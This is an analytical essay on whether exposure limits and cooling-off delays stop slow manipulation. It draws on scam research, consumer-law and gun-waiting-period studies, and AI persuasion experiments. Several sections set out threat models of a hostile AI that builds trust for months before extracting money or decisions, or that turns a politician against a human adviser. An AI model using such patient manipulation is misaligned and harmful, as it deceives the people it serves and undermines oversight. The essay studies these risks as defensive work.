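# Slow manipulation under exposure limits and delays: how to judge whether the limits protect anyone

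## The long con, and the limits and delays meant to stop manipulation

A long con is a deception that spends weeks or months building trust before it asks for anything costly. In a long firm fraud, a name that dates from the mid-nineteenth century, swindlers set up a trading company, pay its suppliers promptly until its credit is good, then take a large order on credit and vanish with the goods. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have arrived at the same pattern through their concern that conversational AI systems could manipulate people. Some protections against such manipulation slow things down by limiting how much contact a person has with the system or by requiring a wait before a decision takes effect. These may not hinder a long con, which is already slow.

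In one composite case, a retired surveyor exchanges messages with a friendly contact he met online. His daughter thinks he spends too long on his phone, so he agrees to half an hour a day and keeps to it. The contact is good company, gives sensible advice and asks for nothing. After three months, or about 45 hours of conversation, the contact mentions an investment, and he decides to put in most of his savings. His bank holds the payment for three days, and the contact tells him there is no hurry. After the three days he still wants to go ahead, and he sends the money without anyone having broken a rule.

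The three months of conversation were the trust-building phase, the part of a long con in which the deceiver is pleasant, helpful or honest and takes nothing of value. Extraction is the moment when the deceiver uses that trust to get money, access or a decision. The half-hour rule was an exposure limit, a cap on how long or how often a person is in contact with a possible manipulator. A rate limit is the same cap counted in messages or sessions. The bank's hold was a cooling-off delay, which is either a compulsory wait between deciding on an action and carrying it out or a period in which the person can still undo it. The daughter and the bank acted as guardians, the people, institutions or AI systems that watch over someone's dealings to protect them from manipulation.

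Neither guardian set a cumulative cap, a limit on the total he could commit to this contact over the whole relationship. Nobody made an independent check either, which would have meant getting confirmation from someone the suspected manipulator had not chosen and had no access to. All these measures are structural protections, which are rules about contact, timing, money or authority that work without anyone judging whether the manipulator's arguments are good.

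Extraction need not involve money. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes influence over a person as a weak link in other AI risks, such as a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) being smuggled out or humans losing control of AI. In those cases the manipulator wants a password or a signature. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Then, over a month, the AI supplies evidence that a longtime human adviser is secretly disloyal. The politician trusts the AI because its work has been useful, so there was no sales pitch to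 arouse suspicion, and a bank hold would not delay a decision to stop listening to the human adviser.

### Protection without winning the argument

Exposure limits and delays appeal most when the manipulator may be more capable than both the person it talks to and the guardian. There is now decent evidence that AI systems are this capable in at least one setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The AI also raised more than three times as much in real donations to a charity as professional canvassers did, so its advantage extended to people's behavior as well as their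 stated beliefs.

One result from those experiments directly supports limits. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from presenting more information quickly. The limits removed that advantage without anyone having to refute what the AI said. This is encouraging for curbing persuasion within a conversation, but less so for stopping long cons, because human fraudsters already run those successfully at human typing speed.

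The alternative to a structural protection is a guardian who reads what the manipulator writes and decides whether it is fair. This is hard to judge because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, there may often be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when a speaker selects true facts to support a case. A guardian who has to follow an argument can also fall for it, whereas a bank clerk can apply a three-day hold without evaluating any argument. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, which is explicitly speculative, opens with a prediction by the writer Wei Dai that future systems will produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience, and that people will then be unable to join a discussion without risking that it hijacks their values.

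In her essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes lists several ways to keep persuasive AI from manipulating society. People could learn to tell systems that manipulate from systems that inform, build other AI systems that filter out manipulative content, or train themselves in critical thinking. Each of these requires a person or an AI system to judge content correctly. She also lists limiting the time people spend interacting with AI, which doesn't require judging content.

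Limits restrict honest contacts as well as dishonest ones. Someone who may consult a good assistant for only half an hour a day loses the help it could have given the rest of the day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that people who add this kind of friction will lose out to people who simply trust their AI. If so, guardians will face steady pressure to set loose limits, and it matters a good deal whether those still protect anyone.

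### Contact time as the scarce ingredient

abramdemski, in *abramdemski's shortform*, a running thread of short notes, asks how many hours of AI chat a day would be a "safe dose". The idea of a dose rests on an intuition that time with a skilled talker turns into influence. Sellers of timeshares (shares in the use of a holiday property) rely on it. They offer a free holiday worth thousands of dollars on condition that the guests spend several hours in a room with a salesman, and intelligent people who swore beforehand not to buy have bought. Anecdotes like that say nothing about how often the method works, but the sellers would hardly keep giving away holidays if the hours did not pay them back.

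The intuition assumes that the talker remembers earlier sessions. A long con requires that memory, or someone behind the talker who keeps notes. A chatbot that starts every session with no record of the last one cannot continue where it left off, so the length of one session matters more than the number of sessions.

Barnes's essay, which draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, supports the intuition with evidence that most persuasion is weak. Political canvassing in the United States appears to have small effects, if any. Where studies do find that propaganda changed votes, the change is about one or two percentage points, though the exposure was often only minutes of television a week. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes also argues that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in ancestral environments,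 so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to change someone's behavior through a short interaction.

But Barnes thinks friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than strangers do, though she concedes that good data are hard to get. Her explanation is that persuasion has been "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". A campaign cannot give every voter a persuasive partner, but AI companions, tutors, therapists and assistants could come close because their time costs so little. *Artificial Influence* (2023) makes the related point that sustained one-to-one contact breeds familiarity, which a persuasive system may then use, and allows subtler methods than a single encounter does.

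Barnes describes two such systems. Her companion bot would have about a 50% chance of forming an emotional bond with a given user after some months and then affecting that user's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. Her assistant bot would gain trust by being right on everyday matters that the user can check, until the user also defers to it on matters they can't check. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". Both systems are of interest now mainly because they rely on a trust-building phase in the sense defined above. Her evolutionary argument concerns short interactions with untrusted parties, so it stops helping once a user has dealt with the bot for months and come to trust it.

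The best case for exposure limits is that if influence depends mainly on contact time, limiting that time should limit influence. But Barnes observes in the essay that a persuader does not have to convince anyone permanently in one conversation. The person only has to come to trust the persuader above other sources of advice and return before the effect wears off. A limit of half an hour a day still allows the person to return every day. Whether the limit protects the surveyor therefore depends on how quickly his trust fades between conversations. If it fades fast, a tight enough cap could keep him from ever being ready to send the money, but if it fades slowly, a daily cap mostly delays him.

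### Hostile AI as a hypothesis

From here on, "hostile AI" means a future system that itself pursues an aim against the interests of the person it talks to and is willing to deceive that person to achieve it. Such a system is hypothetical. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* explicitly assumes one and describes two ways it could arise. A malicious actor such as a foreign state could tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty, or training could produce a system that seeks power. The essay deliberately concentrates on the pessimistic case. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), was about a tenth the size of the standard scenarios of alignment failure.

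In a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, a scammer builds a romantic or friendly relationship with the victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the compounds in Southeast Asia that run these scams, and found that language models were already widely used there. The model is a tool, and the aim is set by a crime syndicate that has to run buildings, control workers and worry about police raids.

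Records of real scams are a good guide to how people respond when someone spends weeks trying to win their trust, because victims would respond in much the same way to a person or an AI. The records are less useful for estimating how long a hostile AI would wait, since most of a scam syndicate's reasons for hurrying would not apply to software.

Influence can also occur without hostile intent. In 2022, long conversations with Google's language model LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that it was sentient. *Artificial Influence* notes that Google had never intended this. Exposure limits might help in such cases too, but the claim below is about deliberate adaptation to the limits, which would not occur here.

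### The claim that limits reward patience

The main objection to exposure limits and cooling-off delays is that they push a capable hostile AI towards patience and then offer little protection against a patient one. It rests on four premises:

1. Limits and delays make fast pressure costly for the manipulator.
2. A capable hostile AI can wait.
3. It can build trust within the amount of contact that the limits allow.
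4. Once the person trusts it, limits and delays no longer change what the person does.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, someone could accept that a hostile AI would wait a year and still think limits are worthwhile because half an hour a day is too little for trust to form. The premises also need different kinds of evidence, and so far some are better supported than others.

The easiest point to study is whether delays make fast pressure less effective. The most useful comparison is between people who face the same pitch with and without a compulsory wait. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* give some evidence that limits on contact weaken fast pressure, since the AI lost its lead over the coached experts when it was slowed down. Romance-baiting scams begin slowly, but Gressel and colleagues report that scammers press for larger and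 more urgent investments once the victim has put money in. A delay at that point might interrupt even a long con.

A patient attacker is a manipulator that loses little by waiting, because it can easily spare the time and is unlikely to be stopped meanwhile. Its chance of being stopped depends on the detection hazard, which is the chance per day that someone discovers the deception or breaks it off. Even a small daily hazard adds up over three months, so data on how and when long cons fail would help test the premise that an attacker loses little by waiting. So would any record of fraudsters stretching out their schemes after a bank tightened its rules. With AI, it is also uncertain whether the system can keep to a plan for that long. Barnes thought that skill at persuasion might arrive several years before long-range strategic planning, because developers can train a model to persuade on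 conversations that last minutes or hours. An AI could then be very persuasive but quite unable to run a long con by itself, so evidence of persuasive skill alone does not establish that a system can be patient.

To find out whether trust can form within the limits, researchers would have to vary the daily allowance, follow people for months and see when they begin to act on the AI's requests. Little work of this kind exists. In a seven-day study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants came to trust an AI partner more than a human one, but a long con can last months. Jacob Steinhardt, in *cognitive security as an ai safety cause area* (2026), calls for large human studies of long-term effects. He defines cognitive security as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions, and expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves. Readers of the post objected that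 few people would agree to a study that might leave them deluded. A reply cited an experiment that paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and then measured their well-being. The same design would suit exposure limits because the experimenters would assign people to less contact, which is ethically much easier than assigning them to more.

The last premise is about people like the surveyor on the second day of his hold. Testing it requires knowing how many customers who already trust a fraudster cancel when a bank makes them wait, and whether they cancel because time passed or because they spoke to somebody else. The story of the politician suggests why the difference matters. The politician stops to think and even recalls occasions when the AI was wrong, but by then the claim about the disloyal adviser has appeared in six other sources, all of which lead back in some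 way to the same AI. Three more days of reflection would give the politician no new information to consider. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how often this would happen.

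## Ask what a delay interrupts: where waiting helps and where it does not

A cooling-off delay can protect someone only if something changes for that person while they wait, because the manipulator's arguments stay the same. A strong emotion behind the decision can pass, or the person can find out something new.

Many impulsive decisions come from a mistake that the economist George Loewenstein named the "hot-cold empathy gap". People in a hot state, such as anger, fear or excitement, misjudge what they will want once they are calm, and calm people misjudge how they will act in a hot state. Someone in a hot state can therefore mistake a passing wish for a lasting one, and a delay gives the wish time to pass before they act on it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, apply this reasoning to violence, citing a finding that domestic violence rises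 by 10% after an upset loss by the local professional football team. That kind of anger will mostly have gone within a few days.

Finding out something new requires more of the person. A homeowner who has just signed for a new roof can get a competing quote, but he has to think of doing so and believe what he finds. People often see no reason to check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Those listeners would have started a three-day wait with no particular doubt to follow up.

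A delay does little against a long con. The surveyor made up his mind over three months, so he is about as calm on the third day of the hold as he was on the first. Victims of romance-baiting scams may well be infatuated, which is a hot state, but infatuation can last for months and a three-day hold will not outlast it. New information may not help either, because the contact has had plenty of time to prepare him for it. Suppose the contact remarked in the second month that banks dislike this sort of investment because it takes deposits away from them. The bank's warning then looks like a prediction come true, and the surveyor trusts the contact a little more. A delay can do rather more against the urgent late demands that Gressel and colleagues reported.

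### Handgun waiting periods

Some of the best-known evidence that delays work comes from laws that make gun buyers wait, typically two to seven days after they start the purchase. Luca and colleagues matched every change to these laws in the United States between 1970 and 2014 with yearly figures for gun deaths. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not. This controls for permanent differences between states and for national trends. They also adjusted for background checks, alcohol consumption, poverty and income, among other factors. They estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 a year in an average state.

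States choose when to pass such laws, and a state that passes one may be changing in other ways too. The Brady Act allowed a cleaner test because it was a federal law, so the states it affected had not chosen the wait themselves. From February 1994 to November 1998, it required a five-day wait for handguns bought from licensed dealers, to allow time for a background check. It created a new waiting period in only 19 states, because the rest already had one or used an instant check. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun did not kill by other means.

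Their results for suicide were less reliable. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% over the full period and by 6% under the Brady Act, but the full-period result did not hold up when the model included a separate trend for each state.

Other studies have reached conclusions close to the reverse of what Luca and colleagues found to be robust. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that, from the fifth year after they take effect, waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 1%, with a 95% interval running from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. For all gun deaths, it estimates a 5% fall, with an 86% probability of any reduction. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes from existing research that waiting periods may reduce suicides, but that evidence on homicides is limited. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic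 Controls* found "moderate evidence" that they reduce suicides.

The 17% figure therefore deserves less confidence than its two matching estimates suggest. Waiting periods still seem likely to prevent some deaths, but some of these may be prevented because the police have time to look into the buyer, not because tempers cool. The gun buyer also has no one encouraging him during the wait, since a shop has little reason to keep a customer angry, whereas the surveyor's contact can keep writing to the surveyor throughout the hold.

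### The three-day right to cancel

Fraud is more like selling than like buying a gun, and lawmakers have applied cooling-off periods to sales for about sixty years. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American laws to an English act of 1964. Michigan passed its own in 1965, and a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in 1974 gave buyers three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Supporters hoped for both of the effects described above. Witnesses at the commission's hearings described salesmen who stayed until the householder signed just to get rid of them, a pressure that ends when the salesman leaves. They also pointed out that buyers cannot compare prices while the seller is in the living room.

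Hardly any buyers cancel within the three days. In a 1981 survey for the commission, more than 1,400 consumers answered questions, and none had used the rule, though many had bought something it covered. In a companion survey, executives at direct-selling companies reported that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days, although about a third of the executives did not know the number or left cancellations to their distributors. By 2010, when Sovern ran his survey, pure door-to-door sellers had become too rare to study. His assistants phoned 1,875 other businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and found 155 that gave customers a cancellation notice and would answer questions. Of these, 35% said that buyers never cancelled in the three days, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did.

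The buyers may have been content, since only 28 people in the 1981 consumer survey were less than very satisfied, and only seven were unhappy before the goods arrived. But more than 80% of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, so they would have discovered any defect too late. The surveyor has a worse version of the same problem, because he may not learn that the investment is fake until he tries to get his money out.

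In one year, 68 people in Michigan complained to the state's consumer council about doorstep sales. The state already had a cooling-off law, but only seven of the 68 had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. They were all unhappy enough to complain, so contentment can't explain why so few tried to cancel in time.

Sovern suggests several psychological reasons why people let a cooling-off period pass without cancelling. One is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. When experimenters randomly gave some people mugs and others candy bars, about nine in ten refused to swap. People also tend to stay with whatever is already in place, which after signing is the contract. And they tend to discard evidence that a decision was wrong, because it conflicts with their view of themselves as sensible. This last tendency is especially a problem for cooling-off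 periods, which rely on people to reconsider, with an open mind, a decision they have already made.

Part of the trouble may be that buyers never read the notice. Among sellers who gave the notice only in writing, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also spoke to buyers about the right to cancel. The gap suggests that a waiting period helps more when somebody speaks to the buyer about it. But this isn't a controlled comparison, because sellers chose whether to mention the right, and the figures depend on what businesses remembered and were willing to say by phone.

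In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern allowed that fewer customers may want to cancel because businesses respond to the law by offering better deals. If so, the rule works through the threat of cancellation, and a low rate of use is a sign of success. This could well be true of roofers. But a fraudster has no better deal to offer, so he can respond only by making sure the victim still wants to go ahead.

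The contrast with handguns involves two differences. Gun buyers may be more impulsive, but the law also makes them wait, whereas a dissatisfied customer has to act to cancel. Researchers at Deakin University in Australia compared a right to cancel with an opt-in alternative in an online survey of 759 consumers. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, their account of the research, concludes that a period which starts after signing does not overcome the buyer's biases. Under an opt-in rule, the sale lapses unless the customer says yes again. That should help people who signed half-heartedly, but not the surveyor, who has looked forward to this investment for weeks and would say yes again.

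The closest match to his situation in consumer law comes from a government study in the Australian state of Victoria. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* notes that consumers rarely use cooling-off periods in sectors where a long time passes between starting a transaction and signing the contract. This is no cause for concern in an honest sale, because the buyer has had weeks to ask around and has presumably done most of his thinking. In a long con, the deceiver has had those weeks to give the buyer reasons to sign. A right to cancel does little for either buyer, because both have made up their minds by the time they sign.

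### How quickly one conversation wears off

A delay could also work if persuasion fades on its own, even when there is no emotion to cool and nothing new to learn. Experiments with conversational AI now give some idea of how fast it fades.

The largest set comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

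Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinions more than the message did, by 41% (about 3 points) with GPT-4o and 52% (about 3.6 points) with GPT-4.5. This matters for delays because guardians often use them to deliver a written warning. If the same gap holds outside politics, a leaflet from the bank is a weaker way to persuade someone than the conversation the other side can hold with them.

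One month later, the researchers followed up with participants who had talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment. Of the two separate conversations in that experiment, one retained 36% of its immediate effect and the other retained 42%.

In September 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a longer follow-up to their study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked earlier participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on political attitudes replied, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI had moved these people by 12.9 points right after the conversation. At the follow-up, 1.9 points of that effect remained (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.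 Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

The AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as the human persuaders did, although there was reason to hope its effect would fade especially fast. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little chance to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend not to last. A few days without messages could then have given people time to think of those objections.

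In the donation experiment, by contrast, participants who had talked to the AI gave much more to charity on the spot, but when they received a fresh £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect on what they gave. A wait of that length might therefore prevent a payment that rests on one ten-minute conversation, but the researchers did not test whether three days would be enough.

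### What three days take away

The one-month figures allow a rough estimate for a short delay. If the effect decays exponentially, losing the same proportion every day, and a share *r* remains after 30 days, then the share left after *t* days is *r* raised to the power *t*/30. With the measured 30-day shares of 36% and 42%, a three-day delay would leave about 90% and 92% of the effect. At this rate, a delay would have to last 20 to 24 days to remove half of it.

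However, the longer follow-up shows that the decay can't be exponential throughout. At a constant daily rate, less than 0.02% of the effect would remain after ten months, but the actual figure was about 14%. The comparison is crude because the two studies used different models and participants, but the gap is far too wide for those differences to explain. Most likely the effect fades quickly at first and more slowly later. If so, the first three days would remove more of it than the simple calculation gives, and how much more depends on the shape of the curve. The table compares three curves that all pass through 36% to 42% at one month.

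| How the effect fades | Left after 3 days | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportion every day | 90–92% | under 0.02% |
| 14% stays for good, the rest loses the same proportion every day | 89–91% | 14% |
| Quickly at first, then ever more slowly | 66–70% | 18–24% |

The last row uses a power law, in which the share left after *t* days is (1 + *t*) raised to a fixed negative power. It overshoots the ten-month figure somewhat but stays within the study's margin of error. On that curve, a three-day delay removes about a third of the effect, a worthwhile reduction. The effect could fall even faster at first, since neither study measured it between the first day and the thirtieth. But if the effect never rises, at least the 36% to 42% seen at one month must remain after three days. Anyone who sets cooling-off periods should want a follow-up survey on day three, which would settle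 the question cheaply.

When a persuasive effect fades by a tenth or even a third, the share of people who change their minds can be larger or smaller than that, because it depends on how strongly each person was persuaded. Someone who was barely persuaded may no longer be convinced enough to act, while someone who was thoroughly persuaded still will be. Delays should therefore help most when people have said yes to a stranger after a single good pitch, and less in a long con, where most victims will still be convinced enough to act after the wait.

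All of these figures also depend on the persuader staying silent during the wait. In the experiments, the AI had one conversation with a participant about an issue and then, as a rule, no further chance to argue. The surveyor's contact can write to him on each day of the hold. If the effect fades by the same proportion every day, it loses only about 3% a day, which a short friendly message could plausibly restore. On the power-law curve, the largest loss comes on the first day, and even that is less than a fifth of the effect. An AI could easily keep up this contact, since *Artificial Influence* points out that such a system does not tire and can check in with a person as often as works best. With regular contact, then, the surveyor could be as convinced at the end of the hold as he was at the start, whichever curve is right. If the hold also stopped the contact from reaching him, the effect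 would at least begin to fade.

The calculation is about political opinions after one short conversation with a stranger, and the surveyor's trust may behave differently. He remembers three months of pleasant exchanges and sound advice, and those memories will probably fade more slowly than an argument about housing policy. The Oxford and AI Security Institute researchers note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and they leave to future work whether repeated conversations sustain or compound their effects.

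## Find out how long a con takes: stages and timing in documented cases

In the surveyor's case, three months of conversation passed before anyone mentioned money, which is ordinary for a romance-baiting scam. Documented cases range from a few hours to more than three years, and a delay lengthens a short con proportionally far more than a long one. A three-day hold adds about 1% to a con that has already taken eleven months. At least one scam worker was ordered to win someone over within four days, and the same hold would add 75% to that schedule.

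American agencies report large losses to scams, but they count them in different ways, and none of the figures here separates long cons from quick ones. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) reports FBI data, released that April, which put Americans' losses to scams in 2025 at nearly $21 billion. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* gives an FBI figure of $9.3 billion for reported losses in 2024 to cryptocurrency fraud, the category closest to romance-baiting, up 66% on the year before. NDTV's *She Knew He Wasn't Real. One Woman's Romance Scam Story* cites Federal Trade Commission data in which more than 49,000 Americans reported losing $1.3 billion to romance scams in a single year, or about $26,500 each. The commission's estimate for all fraud in 2024 is nearly $200 billion, according to ABC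 News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press report. Much of the gap is presumably losses that victims never report.

### What the victims went through

Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, divide the scam into seven stages based on interviews with 26 victims, who had to show evidence of what had happened to them. In the lure, a stranger gets in touch through a dating app, a social network or a message that seems to have reached the wrong number. In the next stage, the bond, the scammer talks with the victim every day, agrees with them about most things and confides invented troubles. Most of the 26 believed they were in a romance, and the others thought they had found a mentor or business partner. Seven had spoken to the scammer by phone and three by video. More than three-quarters had also connected on a social network, where they took the profile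 as confirmation because it matched what they had heard, although the scammer had made the profile too.

In the bait stage, the scammer casually mentions investing as a hobby or a side income. The feed stage begins when the victim opens an account on a fake trading platform. The 26 victims started with $20 to $125. All of them saw their on-screen balance at least double, and the scammers let three of them withdraw some money. The victims went on to put in thousands. The scammers also told all 26 not to discuss the investments with anyone else, which kept away people who might have objected.

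In the squeeze, scammers press victims for much larger sums. This stage ends with the cut, when the victim refuses to pay more or tries to withdraw money. Sixteen of the 26 victims were then told to pay withdrawal fees or taxes, and four did. After that, all but one of the scammers disappeared. Many victims also faced an encore, in which someone posed as a police officer or another official working on the case, and 15 of them paid a further $120 to $1,700. Total losses ranged from $600 to $185,000.

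The bond lasted between 3 and 11 months and the squeeze between 1 and 7. One victim recalled nearly six months of conversation before investments came up at all. But Oak and Shafiq recruited interviewees in a way that favors long cases. They advertised on X, on mailing lists and in Reddit forums about scams, described this type of fraud to applicants, and accepted only those who had experienced it. Someone who stopped replying to a scammer in the second week would probably not have applied. The interviews therefore show how long a successful con can take, but not how many attempts fail partway, which is needed to estimate the detection hazard.

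A victim can also see through a deception long before breaking off contact. NDTV's article describes Jean Booth, who knew in the back of her mind that the boyfriend she had never met did not exist. Everyone in her life had been warning her for months, but she still expected to send him the money. Some victims take years to get away. So when someone becomes suspicious, a guardian still has little idea when they will be safe.

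### What the insiders saw

Of the 145 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. From their accounts, the researchers describe the scam in three stages: the hook (first contact), the line (trust-building) and the sinker (extraction). In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% (roughly 260) worked on the hook and the line, while fewer than 40 handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical work combined.

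Building trust takes so much labor that the syndicates reserve it for promising targets. In the first few conversations, workers find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investing experience, and the team decides whether to continue. They soon drop people who have little money, keep expressing doubts or reply infrequently.

This screening affects how well both delays and exposure limits work. Anyone who reaches extraction has already shown that they are not especially skeptical, so a delay that relies on second thoughts is applied to people who are less likely than most to have them. An exposure limit may help against human scammers regardless of how influence builds up, because someone who keeps to half an hour a day is slow to reply, and a worker with a hundred other prospects may give up on him. The surveyor was unlucky that his scammer didn't. An attacker that can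 keep a slow conversation going with almost no money or effort would not have this reason to drop him.

Once a victim trusts the invented persona, the worker has to pass the conversation to a senior specialist. The insiders said that syndicates do not want a clumsy junior to waste weeks of preparation, and described the extraction stage as short but decisive. However, the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed went on making large investments for one to seven months. The victims probably know better how long this stage lasts, because most of the insiders were junior workers who would have handed the victim over by then. But people who kept paying for months may also be the most likely to volunteer for an interview. If the victims are right, delays are more likely to help, because a bank that misses the first large payment may have several more to stop.

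A victim's trust can also survive the handover to a new writer, provided the new writer knows the story. Syndicates prepare these stories carefully. OPB's reporters visited an abandoned compound on the Thai-Cambodian border and saw a 24-page character sketch of one invented woman.

### How much time trust takes

Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, collected scam durations from victims' accounts on X and YouTube and from a survey of 584 people in the United States, 20 of whom said they had fallen for this type of scam. The table lists their figures beside those from the two interview studies.

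| Source and cases | Time reported |
|---|---|
| Oak and Shafiq, bond stage | 3–11 months |
| Oak and Shafiq, squeeze stage | 1–7 months |
| Gressel and colleagues, trust-building | "weeks or months" |
| Acharya and Holz, posts on X | 1–6 weeks in nine cases, over 7 weeks in seven; one on-and-off case of more than three years |
| Acharya and Holz, YouTube, cryptocurrency investment | 3–8 weeks |
| Acharya and Holz, YouTube, romance | 4 weeks to 6 months |
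| Acharya and Holz, YouTube, romance leading to investment | 2–4 months |
| Acharya and Holz, YouTube, romance with a fake celebrity | victims caught on within hours or days |
| Acharya and Holz, YouTube, romance with repeated payments | several months to a year |
| Acharya and Holz, survey | 1–2 weeks for seven people, 3–4 weeks for five, 1–3 months for two, over 3 months for five |

The cons reported in the survey were much faster than those in the interviews. In 12 of the 19 answers the survey lists, trust-building took four weeks or less, while nobody in Oak and Shafiq's study reported less than three months. Some of the difference comes from selection. Acharya and Holz kept only social media cases with an extended period of grooming, and Oak and Shafiq similarly looked for people who recognized the long pattern. The survey's respondents were people who had joined a website for paid studies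 and happened to have a case to report.

The difference may also reflect how much money was at stake. Nobody in the survey was over 44, and only seven respondents reported losing more than $10,000 to scams of any kind. The victims in Oak and Shafiq's study had a mean age of 48, and several had spent their retirement savings. Syndicates put more effort into targets they expect to yield more money, so they could reasonably spend two weeks on a student and six months on a retired surveyor. If so, the longest cons target the people with the most to lose, and a guardian who sets a delay to suit the typical case will make it too short for them. Nineteen answers are weak evidence for this, though, and some of the study's counts are inconsistent. For instance, the durations it gives for X cover more cases than there were victims.

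### Where the hurry comes back

During the bond stage, the scammers set no deadlines and asked for nothing. Most of the victims in Oak and Shafiq's study said that this long, undemanding period led them to drop their guard. Content filters also have very little to detect at this stage, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of these conversations.

Scammers apply pressure during the squeeze. All 26 victims received several messages or calls a day and offers that would supposedly expire soon, often with a minimum stake in the tens of thousands of dollars. Some scammers in romantic roles grew frustrated when the victim hesitated. Nine victims said the scammer suggested using credit cards or applying for new ones. A hold on the payment could last longer than the panic that such a deadline causes.

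Urgency looks much less common in the abuse reports that Acharya and Holz collected. Of the 1,280 reports that described emotional manipulation, they classed 260, about 20%, as urgency and pressure. That share is probably too low, because their five types of manipulation add up to exactly 1,280, so they seem to have put each report under only one type. If a scammer both rushed and shamed a victim, the report would count as one or the other. The true share of cons with a rushed ending could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all, which is too wide a range to judge how often a delay would catch the last step.

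Missing a deadline may not end the danger either. Oak and Shafiq found that the exclusive offers kept coming until the victim invested, so if a hold outlasts one offer, the victim will probably get another. A guardian could point out that last week's supposedly one-time chance is being offered again. But the scammer can also stop mentioning deadlines once he learns that the bank makes people wait, as the surveyor's contact did. Urgency brings the money in sooner, but after months of building trust, a scammer may well not need it.

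Payment size is another problem, because a hold that applies only to large transfers would let through all the first payments of $20 to $125. By the time a transfer is big enough to be held, the victim has watched the balance grow and perhaps withdrawn real money, so he thinks he has already tested the investment.

A right to reverse a transfer within three days, or even thirty, would often have expired too early to help. Victims usually discovered the fraud when they tried to withdraw money, which could be months after the first large payment, and the scammers then stalled. Ten of the 26 victims saw error messages or notices that their account was under review.

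### Four days for each victim

The best evidence that fraudsters are impatient comes from Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam compound in Myanmar. ABC News reports that he was ordered to make each victim fall in love within four days. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in one month. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, reports that trafficked workers work 16-hour days. If he worked those hours every day for a month, he could give each of 50,000 people about 35 seconds, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message.

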